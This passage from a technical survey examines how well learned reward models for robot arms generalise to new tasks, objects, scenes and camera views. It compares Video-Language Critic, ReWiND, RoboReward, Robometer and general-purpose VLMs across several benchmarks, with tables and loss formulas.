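To judge a new action, the model has to find the right object and also recognize progress towards a result it has never seen rewarded. Two projects tested this in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm.

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on 40 of these tasks and held out the other ten. The model starts from CLIP's encoders and adds a network that processes the whole video so far together with the instruction. It is trained to match each video to its own caption, with a penalty for any drop in the score during a successful video. The training data contained about 1,600 successful and 1,300 failed attempts.

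Four of the ten held-out tasks were too hard for the learning algorithm even with Meta-World's handwritten reward, so the main comparison covers the other six. Policies trained on the learned reward plus a sparse reward for completing the task succeeded 72% of the time (standard error 11 points), compared with 41% (standard error 8 points) for policies trained on the sparse reward alone. The paper's text gives the gain as 34 points, but the averages in its table differ by 31. LOReL's method, retrained on the same 40 tasks, reached 59%.

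The sparse reward came from the simulator and was always correct, so the learned reward only had to guide the agent towards success more often than away from it. This is easier than detecting success on the new tasks.

A smaller experiment tested the reward model on its own. For each held-out task, Alakuijala and colleagues recorded one correct attempt and five in which the arm moved to random positions. The model gave the correct attempt the highest score 80% of the time, compared with 36% for LOReL's method and 17% for guessing. Because all six attempts belonged to the same task, the result shows that the model can measure progress on new tasks, but not that it uses every part of the instruction.

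ReWiND used much less data from Meta-World, with five successful demonstrations for each of 20 training tasks, in addition to the public robot data. To get examples of failure, Zhang and colleagues rewound some of the videos, playing a demonstration up to frame $i$ and then running it backwards for $k$ frames. The progress targets fell from $i/T$ to $(i-k)/T$ over the reversed frames. A video of an arm grasping a cup then looks like one of an arm grasping and dropping it.

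The table compares the reward with other reward models on the same 17 new tasks as in the wording test. It uses two measures from that test, the rank correlation with time and the ordering of attempts.

| Reward model | Correlation with time | Ordering of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Gemini, prompted with shuffled frames | 0.57 | 0.32 |
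| LIV, an image-text model, after further training | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The correlation between ReWiND's reward and time was 1.00 on the training tasks and lower on new tasks, so the reward was noisier on new tasks. It still ranked attempts well by quality, though this was tested on only six attempts per task, two at each of three quality levels. Policies trained with the reward also learned new tasks.

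Video-Language Critic scored negatively despite its success in its own paper, probably because of differences in the training data. Alakuijala and colleagues used about 40 demonstrations per task and many real failures, while the version in this comparison had five demonstrations per task and no failures. Training a model only to give later frames higher scores does little to teach it to lower its score when an attempt goes wrong. How well a reward model handles new tasks therefore depends on its examples of failure as well as its knowledge of language.

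### How new the tasks are

Zhang and colleagues call a task unseen if it requires a new sequence of actions, involves different images or needs a new instruction. On their real robot, "put the fruit-colored object in the box" counted as unseen because of its language. They describe the 17 simulated test tasks as visually similar to the training tasks but requiring new motions, such as closing a door after training on opening one.

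In such a task, the door, the arm, the table and the camera view are already familiar from training. Because of the rewinding, the model may even have seen the door close, in a reversed video with falling scores for "open the door". It still has to connect "close" with the reversed motion, which tests generalization but is much easier than judging an unfamiliar tool in an unfamiliar room.

The 40 training tasks for Video-Language Critic probably also share objects with its test tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues held out every fifth task in alphabetical order, and many Meta-World task names begin with the object. Tasks with the same object are therefore often listed together, so holding one out usually leaves another in training.

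Results from the same paper suggest how much this familiarity helps. On 25 Meta-World tasks, policies succeeded 58% of the time with the sparse reward alone. Adding a reward model trained on all the Meta-World tasks raised this to 78%. A reward model trained instead on 698,000 episodes from real robots in many laboratories raised it to only 63%. Only 0.33% of those episodes showed the kind of robot that Meta-World simulates. The gain fell from 20 points to 5, but the robot and the whole appearance of the scene had changed along with the tasks, so the change in tasks may not explain the whole drop.

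Similar training data can also explain a good result in a newer test. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) evaluated Robometer on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups. Robometer's judgments were nearly perfect in the group that varies the objects, which the paper attributes to "the inclusion of similar prior data" in its training. They were worse in the group that varies spatial arrangements and in the group with long tasks.

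### Changing only the object

A cleaner test keeps the video the same and changes only the object named in the instruction. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboValue* for 35 two-armed manipulation tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 on real robots. Using videos of successful attempts, they measured how much each model's score rose from start to end under the correct instruction and under one that named a different object. A model passes if its score rises more under the correct instruction. They tested changes to the action in the same way.

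None of the six models in the table was trained on these tasks. Flora, RynnValue and Robometer are dedicated reward models, and the other three are general-purpose. The second column gives the share of pairs in which a successful attempt scored higher than a failed attempt at the same task. The third gives the share of cases in which the correct instruction scored higher than every instruction in a set from other tasks.

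| Model | Success above failure | Correct task | Correct object | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90% | 82% | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 70% | 61% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89% | 88% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88% | 79% | 68% | 90% |
| RynnValue-4B | 82% | 84% | 79% | 93% |
| Robometer-4B | 81% | 82% | 54% | 85% |

The second column shows that general-purpose models have improved a lot since 2023. They can now tell success from failure in almost nine out of ten pairs, on tasks they were not trained on. This measure is easier than the balanced accuracy that Du and colleagues used, because it needs no fixed threshold, but the difference from Flamingo's near-chance result before further training is still large.

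Scores in the object column are much lower. Robometer scored 54%, and guessing would give 50% without ties. Its 82% for the correct task is consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that it matches videos of new tasks to their instructions better than other reward models do. Robometer evidently identifies the task largely from something other than the object. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the two instructions equal scores in 11% of the object comparisons, so it preferred the wrong object in about 28%.

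Surprisingly, objects are harder than actions, even though naming objects in images is one of the things VLMs do best. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models fail to connect the object in the instruction with the one the robot handles. If a robot puts an apple in a bowl when the instruction asks for a pear, the movement and destination are right, and only the fruit, which may occupy a small part of the image, is wrong. A changed action is more likely to conflict with the whole video.

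These results show that a model can fail on the object even when its name is presumably familiar. They don't show how much worse models do with unfamiliar names, because the test doesn't separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. Alakuijala and colleagues had noticed a related problem while choosing the design of Video-Language Critic. In another simulator, a model could match many captions to videos just by checking which objects were in the scene. They therefore built 19 test cases in which the arm reached for different objects from the same starting position, so that checking for the right object was no longer enough to match the caption.

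The same failure occurs in robot training. In a real-robot experiment in *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), TOPReward gave high rewards both for picking up an ice cream cone and for picking up a banana. Memmel and colleagues attribute such errors to confirmation bias, the tendency of a VLM that knows the instruction to assume the robot is carrying it out. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot on "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

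One remedy is to withhold the instruction from the VLM while it describes the video. One call lists the objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant. Another describes what the robot does with them, without being given the task. A final call receives this description and the instruction, lists the requirements for success, and scores each moment against them.

The list of objects keeps the names in the description compatible with those in the instruction. Without it, the description might mention "the book with an orange spine" when the instruction gives the book's title, and the final call couldn't match the two. The list depends on the instruction, so the separation isn't complete, but it doesn't indicate which object matters. With GPT-6 Astra as the VLM, the method scored higher than seven other reward models on three benchmarks, including RoboReward's and Robometer's test on new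 recordings. None of these benchmarks changes only the object, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from identifying the right one.

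## New scenes, camera views and distractor objects

When only the scene, the camera or the surrounding objects change, a reward model has to recognize a familiar task in new images, which is often hard. In a 2023 experiment with gears, a change of camera lowered the average accuracy of purpose-built detectors from 98% to 66%, and that of a pretrained VLM from 90% to 84%. On a 2026 benchmark, the best model's average error was fourteen times larger on recordings from one laboratory than on recordings from another. Results from the newest tests conflict on whether training on robot data helps a reward model in new places.

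### New houses

In 2019, Fu and colleagues tested new scenes with 76 simulated houses and 14 kinds of object. They trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on the two sets described earlier, one with new tasks in the training houses and one with tasks in new houses.

Their reward model learns without any examples marked as successes or failures. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, here ten per task. The method assumes that demonstrators favour paths with a high total reward. Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

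$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{D}(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(o(s),a,\ell),$$

where $\rho^{D}(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrations take action $a$ in state $s$, $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ is how often the best policy for the current reward would do so, and $o(s)$ is the agent's view in that state. Suppose the command is "go to the cup" and the current reward would send the agent to the sink. The update then raises the reward at the cup and lowers it at the sink. Computing $\rho_\theta$ takes a complete map of each training house, but the finished reward needs only the agent's view, its action and the command.

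In the main test, a planner with a complete map of the house computed the best behaviour for each learned reward. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial reward | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
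| Reward trained on the correct values | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The adversarial reward comes from a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour. It did as well as the inferred reward in training but eight points worse in new houses. Fu and colleagues expected this, because such a classifier can lead an agent to copy the demonstrations even if it doesn't match the true reward. Both methods used the same planner, so this is the fairest comparison in the table. With only 173 tasks in new houses, each rate there has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

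The cloned policy learned to reproduce the optimal actions. Fu and colleagues take its poor results as evidence that rewards transfer better than policies, but the comparison favours the reward because the planner had a map of the new house, while the policy had to choose each action from its current view. If the command is "go to the bathroom" and the bathroom is out of sight, the view may not show which way to turn. A policy can memorize the layouts of the training houses, but that doesn't help in a new one. Some of the 28-point gap is therefore due to the planner's map.

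The policy also succeeded on only 40.3% of its training tasks, so it often failed even before the house changed. A fairer comparison would have used a policy that also had a map, or one that had time to explore. The result supports using a reward when the agent can plan or practise in the new environment, although a learning agent without a map benefited much less from the same reward than the planner did.

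The images also made recognition unusually easy, because each pixel carried one of 61 class labels, such as "bed", instead of a colour. A bed in a new house therefore had the same label as the beds in training, whatever its colour or the lighting. The new houses tested generalization to new layouts and arrangements much more than to new appearances.

Even so, a network trained on the correct reward values fell from 86.1% to 65.7%. Labels alone don't show whether the agent is close enough to the bed or has put the object down. A common error in the learned rewards was giving the agent credit for reaching the destination while it was still holding the object. Some commands were also ambiguous, because a house could have two beds.

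The best network kept only the strongest response to each visual feature, wherever it occurred in the image, so a cup counted equally on the left and on the right. Replacing this step with a position-dependent layer reduced success on new tasks in known houses from 49.7% to 38.4%.

### A different camera and extra pegs

In the gear experiment, Du and colleagues used a robot arm for six tasks, inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear in a basket. Human operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations. Because real camera images come without labels, raters marked when each task was complete.

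The robotics team built a separate detector for each task from ResNet-18, a small image network pretrained on labelled photographs. Each detector accepts an episode if the first frame shows a failure and the last shows a success. A single Flamingo model, the VLM from the household experiment, handled all six tasks and judged short clips instead of single frames. Both systems were trained only on front-camera recordings. Du and colleagues tested them on recordings from a back camera, and on front-camera recordings with two pegs and a board added to the basket.

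The table gives balanced accuracy per episode.

| Task | Purpose-built: usual view | Back camera | Distractors | Flamingo: usual view | Back camera | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| Insert medium gear | 98.4% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 94.4% | 89.8% | 95.6% |
| Insert large gear | 99.1% | 50.9% | 71.8% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
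| Remove small gear | 97.3% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 82.1% | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Remove medium gear | 98.7% | 53.8% | 93.8% | 83.4% | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Remove large gear | 98.4% | 72.8% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 65.7% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 83.8% | 88.8% |

With the back camera, the purpose-built detectors were close to chance on three tasks, while Flamingo lost at most eight points on any of them. The distractors hardly affected Flamingo, but its average accuracy with them was only about one point higher than that of the purpose-built detectors, which were still better on all three removal tasks. Flamingo was already weaker at removal before these changes, and Du and colleagues suspect this is because the data contained five times as many examples of insertion.

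The figures for the usual view are probably somewhat too high, because that test set contained all the training episodes and only about 4% of it (2,076 episodes) was held out. A drop in accuracy on the other tests could therefore come partly from the episodes being new. This can't explain most of the drop with the back camera. The episodes with distractors were also new, and the purpose-built detectors lost only four to six points there on the removal tasks, compared with up to 48 with the back camera.

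Du and colleagues attribute Flamingo's robustness to pretraining on varied images and text. That is plausible, but Flamingo was also much larger than the purpose-built detectors, used clips and learned all six tasks together. The detectors' training included randomly altered images, which gave them some robustness too. The experiment covers only one new viewpoint and one set of distractors.

### Changing everything, or only the lighting

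Flamingo did far worse when the whole setting changed. On Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday tasks, its balanced accuracy was 99% on the training videos and 62% on held-out videos. Without further training it scored 50%, and 52% with four worked examples in the prompt.

A held-out video can bring a new person, room, object and activity at once, so the 37-point gap can't be attributed to the new scene alone. The clips are also difficult because recognizing the objects isn't enough to tell success from failure. The success clips include the moment when an object starts to change state, such as when a knife starts to cut a tomato, while the failure clips come from just before and often show the beginning of the same action.

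Alakuijala and colleagues changed only the image quality. They made the scene much darker and added random noise to every pixel, then used the reward from Video-Language Critic to train policies on six simulated tasks. These changes hurt learning somewhat on two tasks and did not affect it on the other four. The policies received object positions directly from the simulator, so the changes could affect them only through the reward.

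This is still weak evidence of an accurate reward. The simulator's reward for completing the task had fifty times the weight of the learned one, so a few bad scores from the learned reward might have done little harm. The camera, the table and the objects also stayed the same, so the test covers a smaller change than a new room would.

### Twenty-two models on recordings from many laboratories

RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, covers many more settings, with 2,831 real-robot episodes from 14 types of robot and 23 source datasets. The score is the mean absolute error (MAE) on the five-level scale, so lower is better.

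| Rank | Model | MAE | Rank | Model | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 12 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 13 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 14 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.990 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 15 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.991 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 |
| 6 | GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 17 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.137 |
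| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 18 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.172 |
| 8 | GPT-5.1 | 0.901 | 19 | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.271 |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 20 | GPT-5 nano | 1.295 |
| 10 | Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.903 | 21 | Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

These averages hide large differences between the source datasets. The next table shows six of the 23, with the number of episodes each contributed to RoboReward's training.

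| Source dataset | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD, picking and placing | 0.100 | 0.480 | 0.370 | 2,384 |
| Berkeley RPT, picking and stacking | 0.674 | 0.581 | 0.395 | 1,069 |
| Berkeley MVP, reaching, pushing and picking | 0.577 | 0.408 | 1.394 | 1,218 |
| KAIST, moving objects without grasping | 0.396 | 0.774 | 1.491 | 406 |
| Austin VIOLA, setting a table and making coffee | 1.200 | 0.317 | 0.283 | 167 |
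| Tokyo, two arms unfolding a towel | 1.394 | 1.592 | 1.789 | 161 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one Berkeley dataset and one of the highest on the other. On the towel task, no model had an MAE below 1. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be with a particular robot and table. RoboReward 8B ranks first overall, but GPT-5 mini has a lower error than RoboReward 8B on 12 of the 23 datasets.

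The overall score weights each dataset equally, whether it has 19 test episodes or 1,000. If each episode were weighted equally instead, the MAE would be about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, a wider gap than in the ranking. Most of the change comes from RoboArena, the dataset with 1,000 episodes, where RoboReward does better.

GPT-5 mini may also have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to check the automatically generated grades and discarded the examples on which it disagreed. A human then confirmed every remaining test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's explanation while doing so. The filtering could have removed some of the cases that GPT-5 mini gets wrong, which might help explain how it beat the larger GPT-5.

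The differences between datasets can't all be due to the scene. The datasets also differ in their robots, tasks and mixtures of grades, and the mixture alone can change an MAE. The camera's position doesn't seem to explain much. RoboReward 8B averaged 0.69 on the five datasets filmed from the robot's own viewpoint and 0.65 on the 17 filmed from outside. (RoboArena mixes the two.)

Lee and colleagues split the data within each source, so none of these laboratories was entirely new to RoboReward. Familiarity seems to matter. RoboReward 8B had a lower error than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it started from, on 19 datasets and the same error on one. It did worse on three, each with fewer than 400 training episodes. On one of these, Austin VIOLA, further training raised the MAE from 0.700 to 1.200. But one of the largest improvements, from 1.423 to 0.493, was on a dataset with only 97 training episodes.

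### New recordings at three institutions

Liang and colleagues recorded their own test set, RBM-EVAL-OOD, to avoid familiar laboratories. The paper describes 976 trajectories with six embodiments (five types of robot, plus human hands), three of which are absent from Robometer's training data, but its itemized list adds up to only 571 trajectories from five types of robot. More than half of those 571 show the Franka arm, which is common in robot datasets, so the rooms and cameras are less familiar to the model than the robots are.

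The table shows value-order correlation (VOC) on successful attempts alongside Kendall's tau for ordering failed, partial and successful attempts. "Familiar" refers to RBM-EVAL-ID, the test set built from Robometer's training sources.

| Model | VOC, familiar | VOC, new recordings | Kendall's tau, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
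| RoboReward 4B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboDopamine 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini with shuffled frames | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC 8B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

(RoboDopamine and VLAC are two further models trained on robot data. RoboDopamine normally also receives an image of the goal, which Liang and colleagues left out. The text gives Robometer's tau as 0.66 instead of 0.64.)

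Almost every model has a higher VOC on the new recordings than on the familiar ones. New rooms are unlikely to make progress easier to follow, so the new videos are probably simpler in other ways, perhaps shorter or more evenly paced. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't measure how much a new scene lowers VOC. The paper doesn't give a tau for the familiar set, because the failures there are all simulated.

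Tau is more informative about failed attempts. Without ties, Robometer's 0.64 would mean it orders 82% of pairs correctly, and RoboReward 4B's 0.50 would mean 75%. But RoboReward gives whole-number grades, so it probably produces more ties, which lower this version of tau and may explain part of the gap.

ReWiND's result is the clearest evidence that large-scale pretraining helps. In its own tests, on new tasks at a familiar simulated table, ReWiND ranked attempts well, with a rank correlation of 0.82. In new laboratories its tau was 0.01, even after training on the same million trajectories as Robometer. ReWiND trains a small network on top of frozen encoders, while Robometer adapts a whole VLM, and a large, varied robot dataset apparently can't make up for that difference.

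### What the camera has to show

FailBench, from September 2026, tests only whether a detector can tell if each attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues took the attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and six of the real-robot sources come from projects that were not about detecting failure. This makes the test more realistic, because staged failures can be unusually easy to spot. The best detector's mean balanced accuracy was 0.77.

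Accuracy depended more on what the camera had to show than on the type of robot or task. Navasardyan and colleagues found that detection was close to perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. A push of the black mug should therefore be fairly easy to judge, even on an unfamiliar table, but it may be hard to judge whether a plug is fully in its socket, even when the scene is familiar.

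Examples from Lee and colleagues fit this finding. In two videos, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 recognized the objects but got the outcome wrong. It gave the maximum score to a video of a robot that failed to open a drawer. It correctly listed the box, the black handle and a can of green beans in the background, but then described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. In the other video, the robot held a toy monkey above a towel, and the model described the toy as placed on the towel.

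Cropping the images to the region that determines the outcome raised the best detector's accuracy on FailBench by 2.4 percentage points without further training. Cropping also removes some distractors, so finer detail may not be the only reason for the gain. It can't reveal contact that the camera doesn't capture. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Robometer, which has no measurements of force or of how firmly the robot holds an object.

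### Whether training on robot data helps in new places

The three benchmarks give different answers to this question:

| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Measure | Robot-trained models compared with general-purpose VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench | For RoboReward, the task descriptions but not the source datasets | Error on a five-level grade | RoboReward 8B is narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini |
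| RBM-EVAL-OOD | Rooms, cameras and some robots | Order of attempts at the same task | Robometer and RoboReward are far ahead |
| FailBench | Varies by detector, with attempts from 14 public sources | Balanced accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts | All five specialists are behind every VLM except the smallest |

The results conflict most for RoboReward 8B. Further training cut its error on RoboRewardBench from 0.892 to 0.665, but on FailBench it did worse than a general-purpose model of the same size and family. Several differences between the tests could explain this reversal.

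RoboReward was trained on data from every source in RoboRewardBench, graded by the same rules, so it could learn details such as how far an attempt must fall short to earn a 3 instead of a 4. A general-purpose model had to apply those rules from a description. Having learned such details lowers the MAE but helps little with a yes-or-no verdict in another laboratory.

The failures also differ in kind. Lee and colleagues constructed the failures in RoboRewardBench, except those from RoboArena, by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with another instruction. RoboArena contains real policies' attempts, many of them failures. On RoboArena, RoboReward 8B's advantage over the model it started from shrinks from 0.227 to 0.079. This suggests that a large part of its overall gain is specific to constructed failures, though RoboArena may also leave less room for improvement.

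Robometer's test has real attempts in new rooms, so its results are better evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show general-purpose VLMs at their best. GPT-5 mini came second on RoboRewardBench, where it gave one grade per video. In Robometer's test, its tau was only 0.19, probably in large part because it had to assign progress to individual frames in shuffled order. A smaller test of failure detection, with 100 attempts in new scenes, has a similar problem, because its detection rule relied on irregularities in the per-frame rewards, which suits a model trained to produce such rewards. Robometer scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.33.

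The measures also depend on different abilities. A model whose scores are all too high in a new room can have a good tau and still classify most failures as successes. Robot-trained models may therefore be good at comparing attempts in a new place but poor at deciding whether each one succeeded. None of the three benchmarks tests this directly, because none applies both measures to the same models and videos.

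The rankings above include nothing later than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and newer general-purpose models compare better with dedicated reward models. In the tests described in the previous section, GPT-6.1 Sol separated successes from failures better than Robometer, and Memmel and colleagues' method, built on GPT-6 Astra, beat earlier reward models. But the dedicated model Flora matched GPT-6.1 Sol, so training on robot data still has some value.

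The benefit of Robometer's training is easier to establish when some data from the new setting are available. Liang and colleagues adapted models to RoboFAC, a set of 11,000 robot successes and failures across 53 real and simulated scenes. Robometer's tau there was 0.44 without adaptation, 0.80 after training all its weights on the new data, and 0.79 after training only a small set of added weights. The general-purpose model from which Robometer was built reached a tau of only 0.10 after full training on the same data. That model had learned to give later frames higher scores, with a VOC of 0.73 compared with 0.65 for Robometer before adaptation, but it had not learned to separate good attempts from bad ones.

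## Telling a different task from a reworded one

A reward model should give the same behaviour the same score under every paraphrase, and a lower score under an instruction that the behaviour doesn't fulfil. Either demand is easy to meet if one neglects the other. Suppose the arm has pushed the black mug 5 cm to the right. The table compares the correct scores for this video with those of two useless models:

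| Command | Correct score | Model that ignores the text | Model that accepts only the exact training command |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Push the black mug right" (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Shove the dark mug to the right" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Push the black mug left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Push the white mug right" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model that ignores the text is perfectly invariant to paraphrase, and the literal model rejects both near-misses. The literal model gets three of the four commands right, but only because the list has two near-misses and one rewording. A model that scored commands by counting the words they share with the training command would do even worse. The rewording shares three of the training command's five words and each near-miss shares four, so this model would score both near-misses above the rewording.

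Whether a reward model learns to tell a different task from a reworded one depends on its training examples. If every training video is a success paired with its own instruction, a model that always returns 1 has no loss. Pairing a video with an unrelated instruction, such as one about a drawer, penalizes that model, but not one that only checks whether the video and the command are about the same kind of thing. Penalizing that shortcut requires near-misses, in which the video and command are about the same kind of thing but don't match. Giving several wordings of each task the same high target discourages literal matching. The training data therefore need both paraphrases and near-misses, and near-misses are harder to produce in bulk.

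### Running the video backwards

One way to create a near-miss is to keep the instruction and change the video. Besides swapping instructions, Nair and colleagues reversed the start and end images of their training examples and labelled the results as failures. A recording of the left drawer opening then shows it closing, so it becomes a failed example of "open the left drawer". This teaches LOReL to tell opening from closing even if the two commands have similar sentence vectors, and even if no recording shows a drawer being closed.

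On the real robot, removing the reversed examples cut average success from 66% to 36%. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded for each command.

| Command | With reversed examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the left drawer" | 9 | 3 |
| "Open the right drawer" | 4 | 0 |
| "Move the stapler" | 5 | 0 |
| "Reach the marker" | 7 | 7 |
| "Reach the cabinet" | 8 | 8 |

Successes fell only on the three commands that require an object to move, from 18 in 30 attempts to 3. The model can judge "reach the marker" from the final image alone, which shows whether the arm is at the marker, but it has to compare two images to tell whether the drawer has moved. Nair and colleagues think the reversed examples keep the model from overfitting to objects. Without those examples, it could probably give a high score whenever the arm was near the drawer.

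Reversal can also produce wrong labels. If a stapler has moved, the reversed images show it moving back, which still fulfils "move the stapler". The benefit of reversal seems to have outweighed this problem, since the robot never succeeded at that command without reversal.

ReWiND's rewinding, in which a video runs forward to frame $i$ and then back for $k$ frames, is a gentler version of the same idea. Its loss is

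$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},\ell)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],\ell)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

If a 60-frame video of a push plays to frame 40 and then rewinds for 25 frames, the target rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.25. Some rewound videos show physically impossible events, such as poured water returning to a jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the reward model will never have to score such a video in use.

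Without rewinding, ReWiND became much worse at ordering failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The average difference in reward between neighbouring levels of success also shrank, from 0.41 to 0.27. But the correlation between reward and time on the training demonstrations stayed at 1.00, so measuring it on those videos would not have revealed the decline.

Running a video backwards changes the direction of the movement but not the object, so training on reversed videos of the black mug won't teach a model that "push the white mug right" is a different task. To learn that, the model needs examples in which the instruction changes.

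### Writing instructions that the video only partly fulfils

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues kept the successful videos and had language models write new commands for them. The pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second of the video, along with the original instruction. It describes the objects, their positions and what the robot does, with special attention to the last frame.
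2. GPT-5 mini plans new commands that the same video would fulfil to different degrees, in strict order from worst to best.
3. Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, writes one short command for each grade from 1 to 4. It also receives the commands already written for lower grades, so that it doesn't repeat them.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands against the grading rubric. If they are inconsistent, it rejects the set and the pipeline tries again.

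In Lee and colleagues' example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. This action gets partial credit for the command "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot moved the pepper, but no credit for "clean the pot on the stove."

The next table applies the five-level scale to the mug, using invented commands. In the video, the black mug moves 5 cm to the right and stops beside a tray, with its handle pointing away from the robot.

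| Grade | Command for the same video | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Push the black mug right" | The video meets every requirement |
| 4 | "Push the black mug right with its handle facing the robot" | Only the direction of the handle is wrong |
| 3 | "Push the black mug onto the tray" | The mug is beside the tray but not on it |
| 2 | "Push the black mug to the far right edge of the table" | The mug has gone only a small part of the way |
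| 1 | "Push the white mug right" | The white mug hasn't moved |

The main object and its main spatial relation are major requirements, while details such as a small error in orientation are minor. The commands for grades 3 and 4 must name the same object as the original instruction.

The prompts conflict over how to treat a wrong object. The planning prompt suggests a wrong object for grade 1, as in the table. The validation prompt does too, but it also gives a wrong object as an example of a grade 3 error. It also includes a rule that GPT-5 mini must reject a task description if its main object doesn't match the one in the video. Taken literally, that rule would remove many of the examples that teach a model to check the object. This might help explain why Liang and colleagues found that, on a real robot, RoboReward frequently gave its top grade to unrelated behaviour such as picking up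 the wrong object.

The pipeline also creates failure examples by keeping the original command and ending the video early, at one of several fixed fractions of its length. These clips show the commanded task unfinished, unlike the examples made by changing the command, which show a completed task that doesn't match it.

To measure the effect of these examples, Lee and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without them. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), with the original Qwen3-VL 4B for comparison.

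| Training data | MAE, whole benchmark | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or new commands | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No training on this data | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training without any constructed failures left the model less accurate than no training. In that version, every demonstration had a grade of 5, and the only failures came from RoboArena, which uses one type of robot. The model could keep its loss low by giving high grades to everything that didn't look like RoboArena. Constructing failures only with new commands lowered the error to 1.075, still slightly worse than the untrained model, so the clipped videos mattered too.

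The test set is biased towards this approach, though, because its failures outside RoboArena come from the same pipeline as the constructed examples. On RoboArena, the constructed examples made almost no difference, perhaps because RoboArena's own 7,337 training examples had left little room for improvement. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about how much constructed examples help with natural failures.

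### Comparing two videos

Real failures are hard to use in training because they lack an obvious progress target. If the arm lifts the mug, drops it and knocks it over, nobody can easily say what the score should be at frame 20. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. Robometer's training makes use of this by showing the model an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal lengths keep it from using duration as a sign of quality. The loss has three parts:

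$$L = L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}} + L_{\text{pref}}.$$

The first part, $L_{\text{prog}}$, trains the model to predict progress after each frame of the first video. The target for a successful demonstration is $t/T$, as in ReWiND, but the model spreads its prediction over ten levels, and their weighted average is the reward. The second, $L_{\text{succ}}$, trains a yes-or-no prediction of whether the task is complete. The third is for the comparison. If $p$ is the model's probability that the first video fulfils the instruction better, then

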